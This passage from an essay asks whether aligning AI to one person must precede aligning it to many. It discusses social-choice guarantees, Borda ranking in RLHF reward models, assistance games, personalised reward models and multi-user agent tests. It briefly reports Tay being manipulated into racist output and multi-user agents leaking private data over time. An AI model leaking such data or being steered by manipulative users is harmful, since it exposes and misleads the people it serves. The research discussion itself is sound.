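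How far do errors about individuals spoil the result for the group? Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a sequel with the same main title, worked out an answer. Suppose a bloc of people is large enough to deserve a statement of its own, and some possible statement would earn at least a 5 from every member. If the system predicts ratings perfectly and writes the best statements, the process is certain to match at least one member with a statement that this person rates 5 or higher. If its predictions can be wrong by one point, the guarantee falls to 3. The process may overrate the statement it picks by a point and underrate the one it passes over by another. In general, the guarantee weakens by

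2β + δ

where β is the largest error in predicting a person's rating and δ is the largest shortfall in how well people like the statements the system writes. Errors in judging how many people support a statement, or how long it can be, also raise the size a bloc needs before the guarantee covers it. The authors prove that no other process could improve on 2β + δ in the worst case. In simulations with random errors, their process did much better than the worst case.

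The guarantee weakens gradually, so there is no accuracy threshold at which the one-person component starts to work. A majority can also be more reliable than its parts, as with the building's temperature sensors. If 28 of the 40 households want quiet mornings, and an assistant independently gets each household's preference wrong one time in five, it will identify the majority correctly about 95% of the time.

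Shared errors remove this advantage here too. If the assistant assumes that everybody who writes politely is content, it will misread many households in the same direction. In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues raise a related worry about people who write in non-standard English. If a model predicts these people's preferences less accurately, the outcome may favour others, even though the voting rule counts everyone equally. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the predictions about them so they can correct mistakes.

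### Predicting a person and serving a person

Predicting what the night nurse wants is only part of aligning an AI with her, because a system might know her wishes perfectly and still act against them. A pollster can predict how she will vote without doing anything for her, and a burglar can predict when she will be out and use that to rob her home.

The personalised reward model in the Habermas Machine predicts how each participant would rate a group statement. It doesn't act for any participant, and participants can object if they think the statement misses the point. For the engineering claim, this means the machine's success shows that a multi-principal technique can work with a narrow kind of one-person prediction, but not that such a technique needs an AI that would serve any one participant if put in charge of their affairs.

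In other designs, acting faithfully for one person is a component of acting for the group. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for people who are absent. Each user's agent interviews the user and keeps notes. It then joins debates on a schedule, writes opinions in the user's name, and ranks the statements that agents propose. A voting rule picks the winning statement.

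The evidence on how well the agents do this is not encouraging. The researchers measured how similar the opinions within a debate were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. The language model may have been producing its usual text instead of using the information it had about users. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and similar opinions may reflect real agreement among users. Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted opinions through the site's own agents ever revised one.

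Even so, the site's method of choosing a statement was the most representative of the ten methods the researchers compared. But the judges were language models working from the agents' own profiles and opinions, so the test wouldn't have detected an agent that had misunderstood its user from the start. Designs of this kind are the best support for the engineering claim, because if the agents misrepresent their users, the vote can look broad and fair while counting opinions that nobody holds.

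A weaker standard of faithfulness would also weaken the dependence. Low and colleagues cite earlier work that counts an agent as representing someone if the group reaches the same outcome it would have reached with that person taking part. An agent could meet this standard while getting the nurse's reasons wrong, and often while getting her ranking slightly wrong. But it would fail if it misread her on the one decision where her vote was decisive.

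### Training on a charter

Collective Constitutional AI doesn't need predictions about individuals, because people vote on the guidelines themselves, but it does need a way to make a model follow a text. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the model trained on the public's constitution performed at least as well as the one trained on the constitution that the AI company Anthropic had put together. The same training method therefore worked for both a company and a large group of strangers.

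The method takes a list of principles as its input, and the training works the same way whether one person, a board or a thousand voters wrote the list. Many of the principles in Anthropic's version drew on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many people helped write. A defender of the engineering claim could say that this was a one-principal technique all along, because a well-organised company can count as a single principal and Anthropic's constitution came first. Anthropic's constitution did come first, but the later work seems to depend on a tool that can be used for one principal or many.

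It is less clear how well the tool works. *C3AI* notes that researchers had not yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows any specific principle in its constitution. A good overall score could hide a principle that the model does not follow. Anyone who trained a model on Marta's personal list of rules would have the same problem, so a better test of adherence would help in both cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* raises another complaint that such a test would not resolve, which is that principles chosen by most participants then govern everybody else.

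The AI researcher Rohin Shah made the general case for shared tools in a comment on Andrew Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), an online essay that ranks research fields by their usefulness for preventing catastrophe. Shah asks how developers can give an AI system a training signal that rewards a desired behaviour, which he calls the specification problem. He expects most public demands on AI to be for some property that is hard to define, such as fairness. Developers would identify the behaviours that have the property, train the system towards them, and then check that the property holds in new situations. The procedure would be the same whether the property was "what Marta would like" or "fair to all forty households".

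### An agent for two people and a third person's policy

Another commenter on the same essay, Nisan, gave an example in favour of putting one principal first. Nisan writes that once we know how to build an agent that does what a human wants, we can build one that helps two people draw up incomplete contracts for their mutual benefit, within the limits of a policy written by a third. An incomplete contract leaves some eventualities open. In the building, the nurse and a family with schoolchildren might agree on hours for the washing machines, subject to the landlord's rules, without saying what happens if a machine breaks down.

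The comment says only that alignment with one person "might be" a prerequisite for "certain" designs, which is a weaker claim than the engineering one. The drafting agent would take from the one-person case the ability to follow instructions as they were intended. It needs this to understand what the nurse and the family each want, and to read the landlord's policy as the landlord meant it. It could hardly take loyalty, because it has to avoid fighting for either side, whereas an agent loyal to the nurse would hold out for silence until noon and one loyal to the family would hold out for washing at eight. It therefore takes over knowledge or a tool rather than a working servant for each person.

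Nisan adds that "slipshod alignment" might not be enough for this job. Developers could check this by testing whether drafting agents fail in the same ways as assistants for one person, such as by taking an instruction too literally. They could also test whether a fix for the assistants works for the drafting agents. But a drafting agent might be safe to use before an equally capable personal assistant is, because both parties to a contract have a reason to read the draft suspiciously and may catch errors that a trusting client would miss.

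The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested in the same discussion that once AI can be aligned with one person, existing institutions could do much of the remaining work. A firm or government could use the techniques as if it were a single person, or AI systems representing individuals could deal with one another in markets and democracies. Another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, doubted that single-user systems could easily imitate a democratic one. If only a few such systems existed, anyone who hijacked the interface would gain enormous power. Someone would also have to decide how to combine people's preferences before instructing the AI, and a powerful system might magnify any mistake in that decision. Christiano treats single-principal techniques as components of a solution for many principals, and Kosoy objects that the other components are also hard to build.

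### Can the values come later?

A lab might hope to perfect its methods with Marta and then replace her wishes with the residents' vote. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, calls the general form of this hope the "simple thesis". It holds that researchers can solve the technical problem of alignment in a way that lets people "load" whatever values they like later. Leike and colleagues leave the question of whose preferences to follow outside their paper, which is consistent with the thesis. Gabriel observes that some people who accept the thesis also tacitly assume that the philosophical questions can wait.

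His objection is that the method may limit which values anyone can load. He concentrates on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn as much of a numerical reward as it can. This suits moral theories that also tell people to maximise something, such as utilitarianism. It suits others less well:

- Some theories ask only that everyone have enough.
- Some give people rights that hold even when breaking them would raise the total.
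- Kantian and contractualist theories require an agent to understand what a reason is and to test it.

In the building, the residents might decide that no bedroom may fall below 16 degrees, however much the others would save. A system that maximises a score may instead weigh this limit against the savings. Engineers can add constraints to the optimisation, but Gabriel notes that they have to specify these fully in advance, and that the system tends to respect them only approximately.

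Gabriel says only that it "seems possible" that the methods influence which values people can encode. In some cases from the theory of group decisions, they definitely do. Critch and Russell's Alice and Bob, who disagree about the facts, need a system that shifts the weight it gives each of them as evidence comes in. A lab that had built Marta's assistant to maximise one fixed utility function could not encode Alice and Bob's agreement in it. If the assistant's reward depended only on the present situation, the lab also could not encode the combined aims of people who differ in patience. The lab could allow for such cases only if it knew about them before it finalised the design.

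The best reply to Gabriel is that a reward can score anything a judge can recognise. Graders who mark down every answer that violates a right are using a maximising procedure to teach a system about rights, and they can mark down bad reasoning in the same way. Constitutional AI goes further by using principles written in ordinary language, so developers can change the values by changing the text and retraining, as with the public constitution.

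I would not count that as a full answer to Gabriel, since approximation matters more for some values than for others. A slight error in the building's average temperature does little harm, but if the assistant overrides the minimum for one bedroom on the coldest night of the year, we can't say it mostly respected that resident's right.

The Habermas Machine offers a small test of the simple thesis. Its voting rule is a separate part, so people can choose some of the values later. The designers can replace the rule with one that gives minorities more weight, and the predecessor ran with several rules. But the whole design aims to find one widely acceptable statement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports two criticisms of this aim. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with what Habermas thought deliberation was for. Palomo Hernández argues that the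 optimisation target, the training data and the method of aggregation each build in a view of what deliberation should achieve. Producing a list of conflicting statements in fair proportions would require more than a new voting rule, and Fish and colleagues built a different process for that.

Critch, replying to comments on his essay, gave another reason to doubt that values can be left until later. He argued that an AI system needs a particular structure as well as a particular objective to fit into society, so that outsiders can see what it does and whether it is fair. He would rather build in that structure from the start than hope that systems built without it will transform themselves because their users want them to. If he is right, the residents' needs might affect the design of the building's assistant long before anyone counts their votes.

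Gabriel suggests that the simple thesis may still describe a good design principle, that AI should be compatible with a wide range of values. He adds that developers may have to aim for this deliberately, because it won't necessarily follow from solving the technical problem. A lab that took this advice would test its methods on group targets early, even if it had no plans to release anything for groups.

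### A simple target need not belong to one person

A more general argument for starting with one principal is that engineers should start with something simple. Coherent extrapolated volition, which takes humanity's idealised wishes as the target, is extremely complex. The online reference page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, on Arbital, recommends it only for a project's "second AI". For the first, it recommends a "Task AGI", a system with general abilities that carries out limited tasks.

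The page gives three reasons why the proposal would make a bad first target: the AI would pursue an open-ended mission on its own, the goal is recursive, and phrases such as "know more" are complicated and already contain value judgments. None of these depends on the number of people, since all three would also apply to an AI that did what Marta alone would want if she knew more and had thought longer. A target for forty households can be simple enough for a timer to carry out.

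| | Simple target | Complicated target |
|---|---|---|
| **One person** | Keep Marta's flat at 20 degrees | Do what Marta would want if she knew more and had thought longer |
| **Many people** | Lock the laundry room during the agreed quiet hours | Do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer |

The argument from simplicity supports starting in the left-hand column, with simple targets. It supports starting in the top row, with one person, only if a single person's targets are generally simpler. They often are, because disagreement adds work. But a single person's preferences can also be incoherent. In Arbital's example, someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions.

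A defender can find better support elsewhere on the page. It suggests that developers may first have to build an AI that reliably does what they know they mean, and then tell that AI to extrapolate the target from all of humanity. This is component dependence, because the extrapolation would rely on an AI that serves one principal, even if that principal is a team. The suggestion rests on a guess that nobody will be able to write the target down formally, so developers will have to teach it. If someone found a way to train an AI directly towards the target, the intermediate system would be unnecessary.

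Other difficulties on the page do come from having many people. One way to combine their wishes is to let them bargain, with a randomly chosen person deciding everything if they fail to agree. In a note added in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition, credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in this. Suppose that 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, which would be a hundred times as bad as heaven would be good. A 1% chance of that hell is as bad as a guaranteed heaven is good, so the 1% could demand that all resources go to their own ends in return for doing no harm. Nobody would discover this flaw by working on an AI with one user, because the threat only exists when several people bargain.

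### The inventor's paradox

The case of one person is a special case of the case of many, but it may not be easier. Mathematicians have learned not to assume that special cases are easier than general ones. In *How to Solve It* (1945), George Pólya calls this the inventor's paradox: "the more ambitious plan may have more chances of success."

Suppose a student wants to prove that the sum of the first few odd numbers is always a perfect square. The sums 1, 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5 are 1, 4 and 9, so it looks true. The natural method is to assume that the claim holds for the first n odd numbers and show that it still holds after adding one more. But if the student knows only that the sum so far is some square or other, there is no way to tell whether adding the next odd number will give another. The stronger claim that the first n odd numbers add up to exactly n² is easier to prove. The next odd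 number is 2n + 1, and

n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)²

The ambitious claim succeeds because it gives the student more to work with at each step.

Data from many people can also help a model predict one person's preferences. The reward model in the Habermas Machine can predict a participant's ranking from a single paragraph because it learned from many other people's rankings. A lab that had studied only one person, however thoroughly, would not have had this data. Agreement can also be easier to reach on a more general question. Arbital imagines two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program a figure into an AI, but both might accept an AI that worked out the mass from the evidence. Similarly, residents who will never agree on a temperature may agree on how to vote on it.

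None of this makes the case of many people easier in general. Pólya says the ambitious plan must be based on real insight, not mere pretension. A lab that can't get an AI to follow one person's plain instructions has little reason to expect an insight from adding thirty-nine more people. Pólya also has stuck students ask both whether there is a more general problem that might be easier and whether there is a more specific one.

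## In what order have the techniques been developed so far?

AI researchers have worked in both orders. In the theory of assistance games, in which a machine helps a human whose goals it has to infer, they studied one human first and turned to several in 2020. With language models, they started with judgments pooled from dozens of contractors and later developed methods for adapting a model to one person.

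### Assistance games: one human, then several

Researchers set out the theory of assistance games in 2016, after some fifteen years of work on machines that watch one expert and infer the expert's goals. An assistance game has two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same payoff. Only the human knows what earns it, so the robot has to learn from what the human does. The human would gain nothing by misleading the robot, because its mistakes would lower the human's payoff too.

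In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) extended the theory to a robot that acts for several humans with different payoffs. They say most earlier work had kept to one human and one machine, a setting they call appealing because the two share a goal. So researchers seem to have started with one human because that case was convenient, not because they had tried several and failed.

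Some of the old theory carried over. One of the paper's designs uses a one-human method as a component. It runs the method on each person separately, combines the estimated payoffs (by adding them up, for example), and has the robot maximise the result. But the design relies on people behaving as they would if alone with the robot, and they may have a reason not to.

Suppose the assistant lets the couple with the newborn and the man downstairs each choose the temperature for a trial week, then keeps to the average. The couple want 22 degrees and the man wants 18, so honest choices would give 20. If the couple choose 26 instead, the average is 22, which is what they want. Fickinger and colleagues show that a similar exaggeration works against a widely used family of learning methods, and that a computer can quickly find the most effective exaggeration. In their test on a small grid, a person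 did best by acting honestly when paired with someone of similar tastes, but did better by misleading the robot when paired with someone who cared about something else entirely.

A cleverer rule for combining people's wishes would not remove the problem. A rule is "straightforward" if everyone has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that every straightforward rule allows only two possible outcomes, lets a single person choose, or is a lottery between rules of these two kinds. The theorem applies when people care only about what the robot eventually does.

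Honest people can cause difficulty too. Suppose the assistant lets the nurse and one family take turns choosing when the washing machines start, and their payoffs are as follows.

| Start time | Nurse | Family | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 o'clock | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 10 o'clock | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Noon | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

If the assistant served only the nurse, it could watch her choose noon, copy her, and get everything right from then on. When it serves both people, it sees them choose noon and eight o'clock, their honest favourites, but never learns that ten would suit each of them nearly as well. Each day it copies either person, their combined loss is 0.35. The paper proves more generally that a robot that watches and then commits to one option loses nothing afterwards if it has one human who always picks the best option, but with several such humans its losses can grow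 in proportion to time.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a second version of the paper, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), concentrates on a remedy for lying. If the couple have to sleep at 26 degrees during the trial week, they have a reason not to exaggerate. In an election with three voters and three options, a third of the possible preferences give a voter a reason to mislead when the demonstration has no consequences for them. That falls to a ninth when people care about the demonstration as much as about the result. To rule out lying altogether, people have to care far more about the demonstration than about what the robot does later. If payoffs are whole numbers up to 10, the paper's guarantee requires them to give the demonstration more than ten times the weight. The couple would not meet that condition, because ten years of automatic heating matter more to them than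 a trial week.

The paper's real-life example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn conversation from the people who wrote to it. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks, which was what they wanted but a failure for Microsoft and everybody else. Microsoft released this machine, which learned from many users, in the same year that researchers set out the theory for a machine that learns from one user.

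Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, survey later work on the same worry in language models, where people may misreport their preferences to influence how a model turns out. They conclude that aligning AI with conflicting preferences is partly a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics in which researchers look for rules under which people do well by telling the truth. Researchers working on assistants for one honest user have no reason to study mechanism design.

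### Language models: the contractors came first

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has a less tidy history. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. A person repeatedly picked the better of two clips, each one or two seconds long, and a reward model learned from these choices how to score the agent.

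Contractors made most of the comparisons, but one author made them for two robot tasks because time was short. The authors also gave all the feedback for behaviours that had no ready-made score. One of these, a robot doing backflips, took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. The same algorithm therefore learned from one person in some cases and from several in others.

The contractors judged the clips by a one- or two-sentence description of the task, so they were not principals in any interesting sense. On most of the Atari games, human feedback did about as well as a simulated judge that knew the true score, or slightly worse. The paper lists inconsistency between contractors as one possible reason for the worse results, and it makes sense to treat disagreement as error in a game with a score.

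It makes less sense when a model has to answer whatever people type. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers, four to nine at a time. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

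Pairs of contractors who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time. Pairs from a separate group, who had produced none of the data and had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. These rates are respectable, but they mean that contractors still disagreed on about a quarter of the comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so it was seldom possible to tell from the data whether a choice reflected a mistake or a difference of opinion.

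Reward models trained on the pooled judgments could also predict the choices of other people, at least of people of the same kind. Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the four training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%.

The paper gives several answers to the question "Who are we aligning to?" The contractors' preferences shaped the model, but so did those of the researchers, who wrote the labelling instructions and settled hard cases in a chat room. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, many of whom had come from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees. The paper says that no system can be aligned with everyone's preferences at once, and suggests that developers might later train models that can adapt to particular groups.

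InstructGPT's implications for the engineering claim depend on who its principals were. If they were the contractors, a multi-principal technique worked, by the standard of everyday usefulness, before there was a comparable one for individuals. But Critch and Krueger allow an institution to count as one stakeholder, and if OpenAI was the principal, the contractors were measuring instruments, like the people who judged the Atari clips. OpenAI wrote the instructions, which favours this second reading. Still, no instructions cover every answer to every prompt, so the contractors sometimes had to use their own judgment, and training then had to settle their disagreements.

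### Pooled training is a voting rule

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain how it settles them. A standard reward model gives each answer a score r, and predicts the chance that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ from the difference between the two scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Training adjusts the scores to best fit the recorded choices. The formula doesn't include who made each choice, so if 60 people prefer one answer and 40 prefer the other, training treats them like one undecided person.

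Halpern and colleagues credit work by Anderson and others in 2009 with the theorem that the resulting scores rank answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the average share of people who prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the corresponding voting rule in the eighteenth century. The theorem holds because, at the best possible fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by Borda score.

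Suppose 100 people judge three answers. Sixty rank A over B over C, and forty rank B over C over A. A gets 60% against each of the others, so its Borda score, which is the average of those shares, is 0.60. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so its score is 0.70. C gets 40% against A and 0% against B, so its score is 0.20. B therefore comes first, although 60 people prefer A to B.

If every pair of answers comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.31 above A and 1.55 above C. The reward model's predictions then differ from what people think:

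| Comparison | People who prefer the first answer | What the reward model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

This doesn't happen with one person. Suppose Marta ranks A over B over C but is sometimes careless, so she picks the answer she likes better nine times in ten. A's Borda score is 0.9, B's is 0.5 and C's is 0.1, so the training recovers her ranking. The same method also makes a choice between people, but only when there are several of them.

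B is a defensible choice, since everybody ranks it first or second, while forty people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda's rule favours broadly acceptable answers, and they report the usual complaint that these can be bland. But a lab may choose a rule without knowing it, because the step that does so looks like tidying the data. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers reduce several people's labels for a pair to the majority's choice before training. The training then ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so the winner changes from B to A.

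Borda's rule is also sensitive to near-copies, and a language model can easily produce several wordings of the same answer. If the example also included three rewordings of B, and people chose evenly between the four versions, A would still score 0.60, but each version of B would score (0.4 + 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.58. A would then win, although nobody had changed their mind. For Marta, adding copies could never put B above A.

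The theorem describes an ideal case in which every preference is known and each answer can be given any score. It also requires the best-fitting scores to be finite. If Marta never made a slip, training would keep pushing the scores further apart. Real reward models are trained on a small sample of choices and use one set of parameters for all answers. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that simple models of this kind can rank an answer below another that everyone likes less. So a real system may not follow Borda's rule exactly, and may do worse than the rule would.

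### Learning about one person from many

A pooled reward model can also fail both users when their preferences conflict. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out that if one user prefers a formal reply and another a casual one, the model gives the two replies about the same score. This is one reason researchers have been building reward models that adapt to individuals.

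Few people will compare thousands of answers for the sake of a better assistant. A common design therefore uses everyone's data to learn a small set of directions in which answers can differ, and then estimates how much each user cares about each direction. In symbols, user u's reward for answer y to prompt x is

rᵤ(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V wᵤ

where e(x, y) is the model's numerical description of the answer, V contains the shared directions, and wᵤ contains the user's weights. Marta has to supply only enough comparisons to estimate her weights, because other people's comparisons have already supplied V.

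In models like this, variety among users helps a system serve each of them. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, proves that a system can learn at the best possible rate if and only if users are varied enough that their weights cover every direction that could change which answer is best for somebody. Under that condition, even a simple method's total error stays bounded however long it runs, while without it the total grows at least logarithmically for a broad class of methods. The proof assumes that all users share one underlying set of directions and that each user's favourite answer is clearly ahead of the next. Because the result is about how fast a system learns, it doesn't rule out learning Marta's tastes from Marta alone.

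The results so far are mixed. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports average gains of 2.77% with a smaller language model and 1.99% with a larger one over the previous best personalised reward model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can recognise the answer that suits a particular user, found that current models fall far short of near-perfect accuracy. Larger models were not reliably better. The 20-billion-parameter version of one reward model did worse than the 7-billion-parameter version in all three subject areas, scoring 67% against 75% on questions about society and culture. Kang notes that some studies from 2025 found that personalised methods beat ordinary ones, while another found that ordinary ones often did as well or better.

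Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for the source of any gains. They split each user's weights into a shared part and an individual part, then fitted these to two large collections of people's choices between chatbot answers. From one collection, Community Alignment, they used 200 people, half of whom had made at least 225 choices. The whole model predicted choices about three percentage points better than the standard reward model it started from. Deleting the individual parts changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. For new users, learning an individual part from five choices made predictions 1.2 points worse, and learning from more choices never beat using the shared part alone.

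This could mean that the method is bad at finding individual tastes, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on invented users whose tastes were strongly opposed. A user's own weights predicted that user's choices 40 points better than somebody else's weights did. The method can therefore find large differences of the kind it looks for, but real people's tastes may be weaker or take a form it misses. The study also weakens some earlier evidence. Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce the higher accuracies reported for LoRe, an influential personalised method from 2025, and LoRe's developers told them that a bug in the published data preparation had affected the figures.

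In language models, information has mostly flowed from the crowd to the individual, the opposite of what one would expect from the engineering claim. This doesn't show that the case of many people must come first, since a lab could in principle pay one person to make a hundred thousand comparisons.

### Whose instructions win?

Companies that sell AI assistants already have to decide whom the assistants should obey. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models names three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users who talk to it. The constitution generally has Claude trust them in that order, but the order is not strict. An operator can limit what Claude does for users but cannot turn it against their basic interests. The 2024 and 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, set out a chain of command, with OpenAI's rules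 first, then developers' instructions, then users'. The October 2026 version makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

These are multi-principal arrangements, and they deal mainly with conflicts between levels. If the landlord is the operator and caps the heating at 21 degrees, a resident who asks for 23 will not get it. The nurse and the family with schoolchildren, however, are both users, at the same level. Anthropic's constitution allows an operator to say which users have authority over what, so the landlord could put the nurse in charge of the laundry room. The dispute is then settled by one principal higher up. If the landlord has said nothing, the ranking gives the assistant little help.

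Assistants also have trouble when somebody has told them exactly whose wishes take priority. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models in three kinds of office work with several users:

- The model receives conflicting instructions, perhaps from a chief executive and an engineer, and has to follow the right ones.
- It guards confidential information, such as salaries, that only some users may see.
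- It arranges a meeting for people who reveal their availability bit by bit.

The models were much worse at following instructions when users gave conflicting ones. They revealed more private information as conversations went on. When arranging meetings, they often failed to ask for information they lacked, took more rounds than necessary, or settled on a time too early.

*MuPPET* (2026) examines privacy in group conversations, where everyone sees every reply. An assistant has to consider each piece of private information for each person who will read it. If it knows three private facts about the nurse and writes to the whole building, it has to consider each fact for each of the 39 other households, which makes 117 combinations. The paper reports substantial leaks of a kind that one-to-one tests do not measure. Existing defences reduced them only partly and made the assistants less useful.

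A defender of "one principal first" could fairly say that these are ordinary failures to follow instructions. Yang and colleagues supplied the priority rules, and say they did not test how a model should weigh people's preferences when no rule is given. A model better at obeying one careful employer might do better on all three tasks.

Yang and colleagues offer another explanation, that models learn from conversations with a single user. The chat format usually has one slot for "the user", so the researchers had to put everybody's messages into that slot with names attached. The history of pooled training fits this explanation. Dozens of people judged InstructGPT's answers, but they judged how well it had served one customer at a time, so the model got no practice in serving many people together. If the format is the main cause, developers could start changing it now, without waiting for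 a perfect assistant for Marta.

### Why the order proves little

Convenience is enough to explain both histories. Theorists began with one human because a shared goal makes the mathematics simpler. Language-model developers pooled their data because each contractor could label only a limited amount, and because one model for all customers is cheaper than one for each. Both groups would probably have made the same choices whether or not either problem depended on the other.

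An experiment could provide more evidence about the engineering claim. Two teams would start from the same model with the same budget. One would train it for single users until it reached a set standard, and only then introduce conversations with several users. The other would include such conversations from the beginning. If the second team did at least as well as the first on tests like those of Yang and colleagues, without using any of the first team's work, the result would cast serious doubt on the engineering claim, at least for models of that kind and at that standard.

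## If one problem depends on another, should all effort go to the first?

Suppose the engineering claim is true, and nobody can finish an assistant for the forty households until Marta's assistant is reliable. It doesn't follow that everybody should work on Marta's assistant for now, because the order of the problems does not determine how many people a lab should put on each, or when they should start. Three simple models with made-up numbers illustrate what else the decision depends on.

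### Splitting ten units of effort

A lab has ten units of effort. It spends a units on the single-principal problem and b units on the multi-principal problem. If it spends e units on a problem, its chance of solving that problem is

e / (e + 2)

Two units therefore give an even chance, five give 71% and ten give 83%. The dependence enters through the payoff. Solving only the multi-principal problem is worth nothing, because the assistant couldn't reliably carry out what the residents decided. Suppose, to begin with, that solving only the single-principal problem is worth nothing either. The value of a split is then the chance of solving both:

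a/(a + 2) × b/(b + 2)

| Split (single/multi) | Chance of solving the single-principal problem | Chance of solving the multi-principal problem | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| 8/2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5/5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.51 |

Putting everything into the prerequisite guarantees failure. The even split gives up 12 percentage points on Marta's assistant and gains 71 on the building's.

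Even if the single-principal problem were far harder, some effort should still go to the multi-principal problem. If the 2 in the single-principal formula were 100, even ten units would give only a 9% chance of solving that problem, but the best whole-number split would still leave three units for the multi-principal problem.

The formula assumes that the first unit of effort on a problem achieves the most, but some problems may need a critical mass of effort. If the single-principal problem could not be solved with fewer than nine units, the best split would be 9/1, worth 0.27.

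The calculation also assumes that work on one problem does nothing for the other. This is unfair to people who want to put one principal first, since many of them expect the techniques to carry over. Suppose each unit of single-principal work also counts as half a unit of multi-principal work. Then 10/0 is worth 0.595 instead of nothing, and the best splits, 8/2 and 9/1, are worth 0.600. A lab that expected this much carry-over could put everyone on Marta's assistant and lose almost nothing. If multi-principal work carried over equally well, 5/5 would be best again, at 0.62, but the choice would still make little difference.

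Researchers also have different skills, which is a reason to split the work between the two problems. An expert on voting rules, for example, may add little to a team that studies how neural networks represent goals.

### What is half a solution worth?

Solving only the single-principal problem is unlikely to be worth exactly nothing. Call its value v, on a scale where solving both problems is worth 1 and failing at the single-principal problem is worth 0. The value of a split becomes

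a/(a + 2) × [ b/(b + 2) + v × 2/(b + 2) ]

where 2/(b + 2) is the chance that the multi-principal work fails.

In the building example, v is the value of an assistant that does exactly what the landlord says but has no good way of acting for forty households. If the landlord is decent and the residents can take complaints to the council, v might be 0.8. Christiano's suggestion that existing institutions could do much of the remaining work also implies a high v. But if the landlord would use the assistant to freeze out tenants who complain, the residents might prefer an assistant that didn't work, and v would be negative.

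| Split (single/multi) | v = 0.8 | v = 0 | v = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/0 | 0.67 | 0 | −0.42 |
| 8/2 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5/5 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 4/6 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The best whole-number split is 8/2 when v is 0.8, 5/5 when v is 0, and 4/6 when v is −0.5. The dependence between the problems is the same in all three columns.

The answer changes so much with v because v is the value the lab gets if it succeeds with Marta's assistant but fails with the building's. If v is 0.8, the lab already has most of the value, and solving the multi-principal problem adds only 0.2. If v is −0.5, succeeding with Marta's assistant alone makes things worse. The 9/1 split then has an expected value of zero, because a one-third chance of gaining 1 cancels a two-thirds chance of losing 0.5. Putting all ten units into the single-principal problem is best only if v is above about 0.95.

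Some mistakes about v do more harm than others. A lab that picks 8/2 because it believes v is 0.8 gets 0.20 if v is really −0.5, less than half of what it could have had. A lab that picks 4/6 because it believes v is −0.5 gets 0.63 instead of 0.72 if v is really 0.8. Someone who thinks the two values are equally likely should act as if v were their average, 0.15, and split the effort evenly.

People can disagree about v without noticing that they mean different things by failure. If failure means a product that nobody buys, many outcomes are worse and a negative v is easy to imagine, but very few outcomes are worse than an uncontrolled AI killing everyone. The value of v also depends on who the one principal is and whether anyone will get another chance to solve the multi-principal problem later, which a single number doesn't show. If someone will, v should include the value of that chance,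 which depends partly on how much time there is.

### Thirteen years or eight

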